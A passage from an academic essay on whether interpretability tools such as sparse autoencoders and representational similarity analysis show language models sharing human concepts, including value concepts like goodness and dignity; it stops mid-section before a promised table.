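Grindrod argues that the discovery of millions of interpretable features does not yet favour parts over holism. The first example is chosen to favour the composition view. When a small one-layer model processes "growing" in the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, only four features contribute noticeably. One responds to forms of "grow", another to verbs ending in "-ing", another to words that predict "me" or "myself", and the last to verbs that involve parts of the body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence quite well. But the "grow" feature supplies most of the meaning, and it can hardly be one of the simpler parts that make up the concept of growing. A random sample of 25 features from a larger model, Gemma 2, was no more promising. It included features for references to salt, roofing materials and aviation regulations.

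Sparsity can also leave odd gaps in a feature. If an SAE has one item for the name "Lily" and another for women's names, it can reduce the sparsity penalty by activating only the first on "Lily". The second then covers women's names except Lily. A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, counteracts this by pushing some groups of items to be more general. The most general items that Grindrod examined responded to things like conjunctions and forms of "to be".

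O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to filter out grammar by using translations. They took descriptions of categories such as "author" from databases about academic conferences, translated them into other languages, and kept only the features that were active in both versions. With Chinese translations of the longer descriptions, the correlation between how similar two categories' features were and whether the categories matched rose from 0.18 to 0.35, so the shared features contained some information about meaning. But in their example, only three features remained for "author", and the automatic labels for these mention the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N". None of the labels resembles "person" or "writes", although the original description said that an author is a person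 who writes a contribution.

These are good reasons not to treat current features as parts of meanings, but they are weaker evidence that meanings have no parts. An SAE that can lower its penalty by merging "unfair" with "wages" may well do so even if unfairness is a real component of what the model represents. The lack of a separate "unfair" feature is therefore almost as likely if the composition view is true as if it is false. Grindrod appropriately concludes only that the view is not currently plausible.

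Grindrod then argues that holists can add features to the network of words, as long as the features are countable. But a feature is a direction, and there is always another direction between any two, so the network might need infinitely many nodes with no gaps between them. Grindrod replies that meaning is mostly discrete, so we shouldn't expect to find a third meaningful feature halfway between one for salt and one for air conditioning. Value words are a harder case, because "harsh" plausibly lies between "strict" and "cruel".

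However, holism may not need this step, because points in a continuous space can be nearer or further apart just as items on a list can, and the words of a language are countable anyway. A bigger difficulty is that both holism and composition predict that words with similar meanings will be close together, so closeness doesn't favour holism. If "king" and "queen" both contained royal, they would be close together for that reason.

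### Different runs, different dictionaries

An SAE's dictionary is a finite list of features, but the list depends on how researchers train the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed, the number that determines their random starting weights. They matched features between SAEs twice, once by the directions that detect features and once by the directions that rebuild activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same counterpart both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent were shared. In a smaller model, larger dictionaries overlapped less than smaller ones, although you would expect them to overlap more if SAEs were closing in on one true list. Some of the unshared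 features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single SAE therefore misses features that another would have found.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5 per cent. The unstable features responded mostly to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for their being active less often.

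The unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of the activation space, so they were less arbitrary than they looked. Similarly, you can describe the same position of a town as one kilometre north and one kilometre east, or as 1.41 kilometres north-east. The team reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. Each SAE feature in that plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs, whereas features outside it reappeared almost every time.

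If justice were like those 20 features, SAEs trained with different random seeds would find the same region but different axes within it. A philosopher who took the parts of justice from one SAE's dictionary would therefore get a list that depended on its seed. There might be no unique list of parts, even though the region was real.

Features that survive a change of seed are better candidates for basic parts, but they may still be combinations. A feature for "unfair wages", for example, could reappear in every run at one dictionary size. Larger dictionaries also split features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports that Templeton's team found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In GPT-2, SAEs trained with the penalty had almost no unstable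 features, compared with about 10 per cent for TopK SAEs of similar sparsity, but they explained less of the variation in the activations (83 per cent instead of 89 per cent).

A more basic check is to train an SAE on an untrained network. Gerasimov and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues did this in 2025, using transformers with random weights, and still got features with plausible descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues then ran their own version with a random GPT-2. Many descriptions again scored well on the usual automatic test, which measures whether a description predicts the texts on which the feature is active. This is presumably because a random network still gives different words different activations, which an SAE can pick out. But the share of features that reappeared across seeds fell sharply. So a plausible description is weak evidence that a feature reflects something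 the model has learned, and reappearance across seeds is considerably better evidence.

### When labels mislead

Ronge and colleagues tested whether features of Llama 3.1 8B did what their labels suggested, and some did. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active for coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the favourite drink the model named from a margarita to coffee. But another feature, labelled "references to coffee", was also active for "coffin". When the team suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead. A feature labelled as being about Morocco responded to the letters "mor", including in "morals". Another, labelled "accountability and oversight in institutional settings", was active on about 94 per cent of tokens.

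Labels also failed to distinguish similar features. One layer had five features about coffee, with labels that mentioned things like café culture or wine. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label, but the intended feature was the most active for only two of the five lists. They chose their examples and don't claim that they are typical, so the results don't measure how often labels are wrong. The results do show that a feature labelled "fairness" needs testing on cases that the label should exclude, such as fair hair and funfairs.

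SAEs still separate categories better than a model's own neurons do. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how distinctly each neuron or SAE feature responded to different categories of text, on a scale from 0 to 1. For news topics in Gemma 2, the average score was 0.37 for the model's neurons, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. Of the five datasets, the one for emotions showed the smallest gain, with scores of 0.32, 0.43 and 0.45. This is a little discouraging, because emotions are probably the closest of the five to value concepts. Even a feature that separates sports news from business news well may not be part of the concept of sport.

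### Finding candidates to test

Features can be useful to philosophers even if they are not parts of concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that SAEs do badly when researchers already know which concept they want and well when they don't. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to detect known attributes in 113 datasets and found that SAE features added nothing to an ordinary probe on the model's activations. This makes sense, because an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activation. Wu and colleagues found that asking the model to include a concept in its answer worked better than steering with an SAE feature.

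The successes come from using SAEs to generate hypotheses. To find out what makes people engage with news headlines, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on vectors for the headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions served as hypotheses, and more of them were statistically significant than those from other methods. An unreliable feature does less harm here, because researchers can check each hypothesis without the SAE.

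For value concepts, researchers could collect descriptions of decisions that people have rated as fair or unfair and look for features that predict the ratings. Suppose one feature is most active on stories in which someone is punished before they can give their side. The researchers could then write two versions of a story about a dismissal, identical except that the employee gets a hearing in only one, and ask new participants whether each dismissal is fair. If the answers differ, hearings matter to people's judgements of fairness, even if the SAE divided the activations badly. Legal philosophers already know about hearings, but another feature might lead researchers to something philosophers had missed. Peng and colleagues don't report a test on value concepts, so we don't know how often this would happen.

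An auditor could use the same procedure with the model's verdicts instead of people's ratings. If a feature for formal English predicted which job applicants the model classified as deserving, the auditor could rewrite the applications in a different style and see whether the verdicts changed.

Discovery is less help with the other half of an analysis, showing that the list of conditions is complete. Templeton and colleagues found that whether a dictionary has a feature for something depends heavily on how often that thing appears in the training text. They estimate that an SAE would need around a billion working features to have one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens. A condition on fairness that people take for granted and rarely write about could easily be missing, as many of the London boroughs were. Training several SAEs with different seeds and pooling their features would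 catch more candidates, but a condition too rare for one dictionary would probably be too rare for others of the same size.

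## Comparing the structure of model and human concepts

Even if features aren't the parts of concepts, researchers can compare how concepts relate. People think mercy is more like charity than like theft, and a model's activations may show the same pattern. A match would support premise 2, that training preserves information about people's concepts. The comparisons would also test premise 4, because most of them use everyday objects, while researchers want to trust models on many other subjects.

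### Two tables of similarities

Nobody can line up a person's concept of mercy with a list of 3,584 numbers. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets round this by comparing relations instead. Researchers make one table of how similar each pair of items is for people and another for the model, then correlate the two. The human figures usually come from ratings, and the model's from cosine similarities between activations. Four items make six pairs, as in this invented example:

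| Pair | People | Model | Rank for people | Rank for model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercy–charity | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Cruelty–theft | 0.70 | 0.60 | 2 | 2 |
| Charity–theft | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3 | 4 |
| Mercy–theft | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4 | 5 |
| Charity–cruelty | 0.15 | 0.10 | 5 | 6 |
| Mercy–cruelty | 0.10 | 0.30 | 6 | 3 |

Researchers often correlate the ranks, because a rating of 0.6 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 need not mean the same thing. If $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks and $n$ is the number of pairs, the rank correlation is

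$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times (0+0+1+1+1+9)}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.66$$

Most of the error comes from the pair mercy and cruelty, which people rate least similar but the model ranks third most similar. Language models often make this mistake because opposites occur in similar contexts.

The score doesn't show which pair the model misranked. Another model would also score 0.66 if it ranked mercy–cruelty last, as people do, but put mercy–charity fourth, behind cruelty–theft, charity–theft and mercy–theft. That model would represent charity as more like theft than like mercy.

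A model that captures only coarse distinctions can also outscore one that captures finer ones. Suppose a third model only separates good deeds from bad ones, giving 0.7 to mercy–charity and cruelty–theft and 0.2 to the other four pairs. It scores 0.83, higher than the model in the table, although it can't distinguish mercy from charity. The score also depends on the choice of statistic. The ordinary correlation between the raw numbers in the table is 0.94, because an error of 0.20 is small compared with the gap between the two similar pairs and the rest.

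With four items, a score of 0.66 could easily be luck. Six of the 24 ways to assign the model's four vectors to the four words score at least 0.66, including the correct one. An incorrect assignment that swaps mercy and charity scores 0.77. Studies therefore need far more than four items.

A single score can also hide disagreement among people. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs on a screen so that similar ones lay close together, and to do the same with captions describing the photographs. When the team averaged everyone's similarity tables, the tables for photographs and captions correlated at 0.78. The average correlation between individuals' tables was only 0.16. Much of this difference is presumably due to noise, which averaging cancels out, but averaging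 removes real differences between people just as effectively. Models seem to match the average better than they match the differences between people. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* reports that ratings by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a structure very close to the human one, but that the variation between people was hard to reproduce.

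### Choosing the odd one out

Rating the similarity of every pair of 1,854 objects would require rating over 1.7 million pairs. Researchers can avoid this by showing people three objects at a time and asking which is least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object sets the context for comparing the other two. For example, people would group tomato with milk if the third object were a table, because both are food, but they might not if it were wine.

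An algorithm then scores each object on a few dozen dimensions. No score is negative and most are close to zero, which makes the dimensions easier to interpret. The algorithm adjusts the scores until the dot products between objects' scores predict people's choices. Suppose there were only two dimensions, food and drink, with tomato at (1, 0), milk at (1, 1), wine at (1, 1) and table at (0, 0). Tomato and milk have a dot product of 1 with each other, and both have a dot product of 0 with table, so table is the odd one out. Milk and wine have a dot product of 2, so if wine replaces table, tomato is the odd one out.

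*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gave this task to ChatGPT-3.5, using written descriptions, and to Gemini Pro Vision, using pictures. The team collected 4.7 million choices about the 1,854 objects. This is under half a per cent of the possible triplets, but the algorithm can fill in the rest. It found 66 interpretable dimensions, such as one about animals, that predicted the models' choices. Objects clustered much as they do for people. The team compared the models with a human dataset of the same size, from 12,340 participants, which Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) describe in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. The models' dimensions also matched activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, faces and places.

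These dimensions summarise the models' choices, so they are not directions in the models' activations. This may not matter to a researcher who wants to know how people group objects. But the study provides little evidence about premise 3 because it doesn't examine the activations, and an auditor would still have to find out what inside the model produces the choices.

Researchers can also train a model's concepts to resemble human ones. According to *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a vision model trained on human odd-one-out choices predicted new choices 61.7 per cent of the time. Because people disagree with one another, the highest achievable accuracy was 66.7 per cent. This agreement is useful for building models, but it isn't independent evidence about people, because the model was trained on human answers.

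### Concepts inferred from descriptions

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B a few descriptions, each followed by the word it described. They then gave it a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", which the model should complete with "moon", and used the activation for that description as the model's representation of the concept. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, because each meaning has its own description.

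The model produced exactly the right word 80 per cent of the time after one example and 89 per cent after 24. To check that it wasn't just copying, the team included a misleading example that paired the description being tested with a random symbol. When this was the only example, the model repeated the symbol. As the team added correct examples describing other things, the model gave the right word more often.

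They then compared the activations with human judgements, and did the same with FastText, which, like word2vec, gives each word a single vector.

| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with people's similarity ratings of word pairs | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Odd-one-out choices predicted correctly | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Objects sorted into the category people give them | 90.6% | 77.9% |

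Random guessing would pick the odd one out a third of the time, and disagreement between people limited accuracy to 67.7 per cent. The language model's accuracy was a little over halfway between those figures. The model did better on scales such as the size of animals or the danger of places. Grand and colleagues had used 52 such scales and got a median correlation with people's ratings of 0.47 by projecting word vectors. The model's median correlation on the same scales was 0.82, and all but four of its correlations exceeded 0.5. The weakest was for rating clothes by age.

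Finally, Xu and colleagues compared the model's activations with brain scans of three people looking at pictures of the objects. For each small region of the brain, they fitted a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's activation to predict how strongly the region would respond. The predictions were well above chance, especially in areas that respond to particular categories such as faces and places. This is striking because the model learned only from text. But a weighted sum of thousands of numbers can fit many different patterns, so its success, like a probe's, shows only that the activation contains the information. The similarity comparisons are more demanding in this respect because they have no weights to adjust.

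For objects, this is good evidence for premise 2. The model was a base model, so any resemblance to people came from predicting text, not from post-training. The structure was also fairly stable. The table of similarities after one example in the prompt correlated at 0.80 with the table after 120 examples, and the table after 24 examples correlated with it at 0.97. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) had found the opposite. The two results are compatible, since Xu and colleagues used a later model and changed only the examples, not the task. Stability across different tasks would be stronger evidence.

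Xu and colleagues add that models don't necessarily draw on these representations when they write ordinary text. If that's right, the study supports premise 2 but not premise 6.

### Where the likeness gives out

Llama 3 did worst on odd-one-out choices that people made by colour or texture. People who have been blind from birth also know colour differently from sighted people, so text may be a poor way to learn about colour. Models' ratings of words agree best with people's for features unrelated to the senses, less well for sensory features, and least for features that involve moving the body. Models that have also learned from images do better on visual features.

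Whether training on images improves the overall match is less clear. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2025) reported that multimodal models agreed with human choices more consistently in Du and colleagues' comparison. Studdiford and colleagues tested 77 open models on 128 of the same objects and found that training on images was associated with slightly worse agreement, after controlling for other differences between the models. However, few of their models were multimodal, and they presented the objects as words.

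In the same study, instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the best predictor of a human-like structure, ahead of the number of parameters and the amount of training text. This could mean that post-training changes a model's concepts, or only that base models are bad at answering questions. Studdiford and colleagues compared answers, so even a model with a perfectly human-like structure would have scored badly if it often misunderstood the task. Xu and colleagues' results with a base model make the second explanation more plausible. General ability was not enough to produce a close match, since several weaker open models matched people more closely than GPT-5.4 did.

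Models capture broad distinctions better than fine ones. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used data from three psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people had judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories such as furniture and birds. They used an algorithm to group the items by their vectors in more than 40 models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups scored about 0.55 for agreement with the human categories. BERT, which is much smaller and older than most of the other models, scored 0.60.

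The models matched human judgments poorly within categories. People think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, so the vector for "bird" should be closer to the one for "robin" than to the one for "penguin". For most models, the correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. Typicality effects are the main evidence for prototype theory, so this result should discourage anyone who thinks concepts are prototypes. The method may be part of the problem, since most of these figures come from the starting vectors, which are the same in every context. But the layers that sorted items best into categories did even worse on typicality.

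Shani and colleagues also claim that models compress categories more tightly than people do. Their score adds the number of bits that an item's group provides about which item it is to a measure of how spread out the items in each group are, and a lower total is better. Putting mercy, charity, cruelty and theft into one group provides 0 bits but leaves a lot of spread. Four separate groups provide 2 bits and leave no spread, and two groups of two provide 1 bit and leave a little. The models' groups always had a lower total than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep richer and less tidy concepts that are useful for other things. That may be right, but the algorithm that formed the models' groups looks for groups with little spread, which is one of the two parts of the score, so the human categories were unlikely to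 get a lower total.

The difficulty with fine structure also appears in figurative language. For *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues asked 211 students and several models to rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning. The sentences included idioms, jokes and slang, for example "This food is gas". They compared the ratings directly, then used RSA to compare which sentences had similar ratings. The table gives the results for the two versions of the prompt.

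| Model | Agreement on ratings | Agreement on structure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 and 0.76 | 0.63 and 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 and 0.71 | 0.61 and 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 and 0.69 | 0.49 and 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 and 0.30 | 0.49 and 0.19 |

Agreement on ratings was higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Bollepally and colleagues infer that similar answers can come from different underlying representations. This inference is shaky because both columns come from the same ratings and neither uses activations. The first column averages the ratings over all the sentences of a type, which cancels many errors, whereas the second compares individual sentences, so some gap would be likely even if the models made only random errors. The study is better evidence that agreement on averages can hide mistakes about particular sentences. The models had most trouble with idioms, humour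 and slang, where the words alone don't convey the meaning, and larger Gemma models were not consistently better.

### Why separately built models agree

Models from different developers often represent the same pairs of concepts as similar. Xu and colleagues compared 67 models and found that the ones good at inferring concepts from descriptions had similar structures, while the weak ones differed from the good ones and from each other. Models whose structure more closely matched that of Llama 3 70B also tended to do better on other language and reasoning tests, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

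In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed an explanation they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as neural networks grow and learn from more varied data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, text and images are the shadows, and models learn to represent the reality that produces them.

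Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, set out the reasoning behind this. The world consists of events, and some of them occur together more often than chance would predict. For two events $a$ and $b$, the measure is

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If lightning occurs in a tenth of all scenes, thunder in a tenth, and both in a twentieth, they occur together 0.05/0.01 = 5 times as often as they would if they were independent. The logarithm of this ratio is about 1.6. If texts, photographs and recordings each registered every event exactly once, without loss, the table of these logarithms for all pairs of events would be the same for all three. Some common training methods push the dot products of a model's vectors towards the values in this table. With unlimited data and capacity, models trained this way on different media would have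 the same vectors except for a rotation, which leaves all the similarities unchanged.

Real data don't meet the assumption. A sentence about a cup rarely mentions its colour, which is probably why text-trained models are weak on colour, and a lot of writing doesn't report events. Ramidi and Scharp also point out that dragons are near serpents and monsters in English texts, in Portuguese texts and in pictures. This structure is shared even though dragons don't exist.

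Ramidi and Scharp separate five claims that Huh and colleagues conflated: that representations share a structure, that the shared part is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures what is fundamental in reality. They accept the first claim, reject the last, and take no position on the others. One reason they reject the last is that many philosophers deny that value words such as "good" and "ought" describe the world, and most of those who think they do would say that goodness depends on more basic facts. This is a fair objection, but the shared structure could still be accurate about less fundamental things, such as which actions cause suffering.

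Shared training text is a simpler explanation of why language models agree with each other, but it doesn't explain why they agree with vision models trained separately. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched words to kinds of image without any labelled pairs, using only the similarities among the words and those among the images. In a small test with ten categories, they matched all ten correctly at best. On a standard set of images with ten categories, their method classified 51 per cent of the images correctly, against 10 per cent for guessing.

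Even so, people took the photographs as well as writing the texts. They pointed their cameras at things that interested them, usually from eye level, and the cameras recorded light that human eyes can see. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that the patterns in both media come from human experience, which depends partly on the world. This explanation covers imaginary things such as dragons as well as real things such as thunder. Researchers who study people should hope it is right, because if models converged on reality itself, they would provide evidence about human concepts only where people had understood reality correctly.

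Comparing models trained on texts from societies that had little contact with one another would help separate these explanations for a word like "dignity". Comparing more models trained on the same web pages would not. If "dignity" had the same neighbours in all of these models, shared text would be an unlikely explanation. The comparison would not settle what dignity is, because a moral realist could still say that the societies had discovered the same moral facts, and a sceptic could say that people everywhere have similar needs.

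### Similar structure, different mechanism

Two systems can organise the same items in the same way and still arrive at their answers differently. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes an experiment by Jang and colleagues in which people and models rated sentences for naturalness. Without a picture, the models' ratings had rank correlations of up to 0.89 with people's. When a picture came first, the models' ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, but people's hardly changed. The high correlation did not reveal this difference, and Lappin suggests that it arises because people filter the picture out, while models take everything in the context into account.

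A geometric description can also fit one human activity but not another. A system can complete "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" with the same vector arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen". *Large Language Models Provide Support for the Theory of Analogy* (2026) concludes that this arithmetic may be a poor description of how people come up with analogies, but that it does capture how they judge them. A study that tested only how people judge analogies might have wrongly concluded that they also come up with them this way.

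The objection matters less if the model is only an instrument for measuring which things people find similar, but it matters a great deal for premise 4, because different mechanisms can agree on every case in a test and disagree on the next one. For example, people might judge a division of money by what each person contributed, while a model checks whether the shares are equal. If everyone in the test contributed the same amount, the model's judgements will match people's, but they will differ once one person has contributed more. Researchers can look for such differences by deliberately changing the conditions, as Jang and colleagues did with the pictures, but they first have to think of which conditions to change.

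### From chairs to dignity

Most of this evidence concerns physical things such as chairs, tomatoes and robins. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the 66 dimensions that explain people's odd-one-out choices. Most describe what objects are, what they look like or what people do with them, such as "food-related", "tubular" and "red". A few, such as "valuable or precious" and "weapon-related or danger-related", are closer to evaluation, but none of the 66 would help distinguish mercy from charity.

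Models may do better with dignity than with chairs, because dignity has no colour or texture, which are the features that text-trained models capture least well, and because people also learn about it largely through language. However, Studdiford and colleagues found that models matched people better on concrete and typical items and worse on words with several meanings. "Dignity" is abstract and can mean rank, composure or a worth that all human beings have. A lack of sensory experience may also matter for thick concepts such as cruelty. Someone who has never felt pain could learn from books when to call a joke or a punishment cruel, but might misjudge how cruel it was.

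The closest to a direct test is Studdiford and colleagues' second experiment, which used 213 words for emotions. Instruction tuning was again the strongest predictor of human-like structure, and several other results for objects also held for emotions. This shows that the same factors matter for a more abstract set of concepts, but not that models match people as closely on emotions as they do on objects.

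Disagreement between people causes a different problem. People mostly agree about chairs, so an average of their similarity ratings describes nearly everyone fairly well. But suppose half of a population rates the similarity between dignity and choosing how to live and die at 0.9, and between dignity and the sanctity of life at 0.3, while the other half gives the opposite ratings. Both averages are 0.6. A model that reproduced these averages exactly would get a perfect score without matching anyone's concept of dignity.

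Disagreement among people also makes a model look better than it is when researchers measure it against the human limit. If people's odd-one-out choices about value words varied so much that the best possible predictor was right 40 per cent of the time, a model that was right 39 per cent of the time would be almost at the limit but only slightly better than guessing. Researchers should therefore report both the limit and the model's share of it, and calculate them separately for groups that disagree.

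Success with objects raises the probability that a model has also learned the structure of value concepts, because a method that failed on objects would be hard to trust on values. But objects are not a random sample of the concepts that interest moral philosophers or auditors, so the error rate on objects isn't an estimate of the error rate on value concepts. Researchers could run the same experiments with value words, showing people and models triplets such as dignity, respect and obedience. They could also include short descriptions of cases, such as a nurse who bathes a patient without closing the curtain. A few thousand human answers would be enough for a first test with a few dozen items, far fewer than the 4.7 million already collected about objects.

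## One notion of good or several

People apply the word "good" to almost anything. A good deed may help someone, a good meal tastes nice, and a good sentence is at least grammatical. Perhaps these things share a property that makes them all good, or perhaps "good" means something different each time. Researchers can similarly ask whether a language model represents good deeds and good sentences along the same direction.

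G.E. Moore argued in 1903 that goodness is a single property, too simple to define. If someone proposes that "good" means "pleasant", we can still sensibly ask whether everything pleasant is good, and Moore thought we could ask the same kind of question about any other definition. He concluded that goodness is a property of its own kind, unlike the natural properties that science studies.

Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), objected that a thing can only be a good something, such as a good car, and never just good. This makes "good" different from "red". Suppose you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together you know that it is a red car. You could not learn that it is a good car by combining one person's finding that it is good with another's that it is a car. "Good" works more like "big". A big flea is not a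 big animal, and a good tennis stroke is not necessarily a good human act, although every tennis stroke is a human act.

The traits that make a knife good differ from those that make a stomach good, but this doesn't make the word "good" ambiguous, because the traits depend in a regular way on what a knife or a stomach is. In the same way, squaring 2 doubles it and squaring 3 triples it, but "square of" means the same in both cases. "Good" could therefore express one concept without picking out one property. Critics reply that "bad" sometimes seems to stand alone, since you can think a nuclear missile is bad without thinking it is a bad missile. Geach would ask what it is bad as, or bad for. He says that Caesar's murder was bad for a living organism but a good fate for a man who wanted to be worshipped, and that it makes no sense to ask whether it was a good event.

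Georg Henrik von Wright (1963), in *The varieties of goodness*, denied that any single concept covers all these uses. Lassi Jakola lists von Wright's main varieties as instrumental, technical, hedonic, utilitarian and medical goodness, plus the good of a being, which is its welfare. A good knife has instrumental goodness, a good carpenter technical goodness, and a good meal hedonic goodness. Moral goodness is not on the list because von Wright derives it from what is beneficial. Wiggins (2009) looks for an order behind the variety, building on Aristotle's idea that we call a diet and a complexion healthy because of how each relates to the health of a body. Many kinds of goodness might similarly get their name from their relation to one central case, a being that is faring well.

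### Three dimensions of meaning

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues developed the semantic differential, a survey in which people rate words on scales between opposites, such as soft and hard or beautiful and ugly. Many scales don't literally apply to the word being rated, so people may have to say whether winter is kind or cruel. Even so, across hundreds of words and dozens of scales, three dimensions account for most of the differences between words: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, report that researchers found the same three dimensions in many different countries and cultures.

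Researchers find such dimensions with principal components analysis. It looks for the weighted combination of scales along which the words differ most, then for the best combination to describe the remaining differences, and so on. Each combination is called a component. If there are $k$ scales and every pair has the same positive correlation $r$, the first component's share of the total variance is

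$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

With 32 uncorrelated scales, each principal component accounts for 1/32 of the variance, or about 3 per cent. If every pair of scales correlated at 0.2, the first component's share would rise to 7.2/32, or 22.5 per cent. Weak correlations among many scales can therefore produce a large shared dimension, even if people can easily tell any two of the scales apart.

Kozlowski and Boutyline looked for these dimensions inside Llama models. Their survey repeated one from 1958, with the same 360 words and some new scales, such as free–unfree and equal–unequal. On average, 24 people rated each word on each scale. To get a vector for each word, they gave the model four prompts, such as a request to define the word, and averaged the activations. The words' projections correlated with people's ratings on all 32 scales.

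Kozlowski and Boutyline also found that the cosine similarities between the models' directions closely followed the correlations between the scales in the survey. People tend to rate soft things as kind, for example, so a model that shares this association should have soft–hard and kind–cruel directions that point partly the same way. The first three components accounted for over 45 per cent of the variance of the 32 directions in the model with 3 billion parameters, and over 33 per cent in the one with 70 billion. If all the directions had been at right angles, three components would have accounted for about 9 per cent.

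In both the survey and the models, the first component closely matched evaluation. The second and third matched less well individually, but the three components together captured much of the same variation in the models as in people. Some of the overlap may come from the words themselves. If several of the negative words begin with "un-", subtracting them would leave a trace of the prefix in several directions. This probably explains only a small part of the result, because each direction averages ten pairs of opposites.

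Kozlowski and Boutyline then steered the models to see whether the overlap affects the models' answers. They added the direction for one scale to the activations for a word and asked the model to rate the word on another scale. Steering "piano" towards beautiful, for example, might make the model more likely to call it soft. This spillover was roughly proportional to the cosine similarity between the two directions. Spillovers were much smaller in the larger model, but so was the effect of steering on the intended scale.

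The 2025 study had found a similar structure in models' starting vectors, which are the same in every context. In three Gemma models, three components accounted for between 40 and 55 per cent of the variation in 301 words' positions on 28 scales. The first was again evaluation, while the second was closer to vibrancy than to potency, with scales such as bland–savoury. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a transformation that reduces the overlap between directions, the average correlation with people's ratings fell by about 20 per cent. They concluded that the overlap reflects real associations between meanings. That is plausible, but the transformation also magnifies dimensions along which words barely vary, so added noise could explain part of the drop.

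### Deeds, grammar and prices

Overlap between notions of good seems more harmful when a model uses it to judge conduct. An earlier study by Leshinskaya and Chakroff, *Value as Semantic Embedding* (2023), tried to find separate moral and selfish values in vectors from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. "Winning the lottery" got a high moral score and "losing my wallet" a low one, though neither is a moral achievement or failing.

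Cho, Li and Leshinskaya compared moral, grammatical and economic value in *Value Entanglement*. They wrote two sets of 68 sentences about 17 actions, from donating a kidney to a stranger to planning an attack on a crowd. In the first set, each action appears in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In the second, the four versions are grammatical, but each places the action near an object with a different price. For example, the nurse at the kidney donation wears a watch that costs from 25 to 39,500 dollars, depending on the version.

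One group of people rated the sentences in the first set for morality and another rated the same sentences for grammar, both from −10 to 10, with 41 raters for each sentence. The two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. The kidney sentence scored 9.05 for morality and 8.88 for grammar when it had no errors, and 8.66 and −7.00 in the version with the most errors. For the objects, the team used retail prices as the standard instead of human ratings.

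The models' moral ratings correlated with people's at between 0.91 and 0.99, and grammatical errors and prices hardly affected them. But morality did affect the models' other ratings. For example, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to an error-free sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to an ungrammatical sentence about paying for clean water in villages hit by drought. People rated the first sentence as more grammatical.

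The table shows how some of the models' grammar and price ratings correlated with the right standard and with morality.

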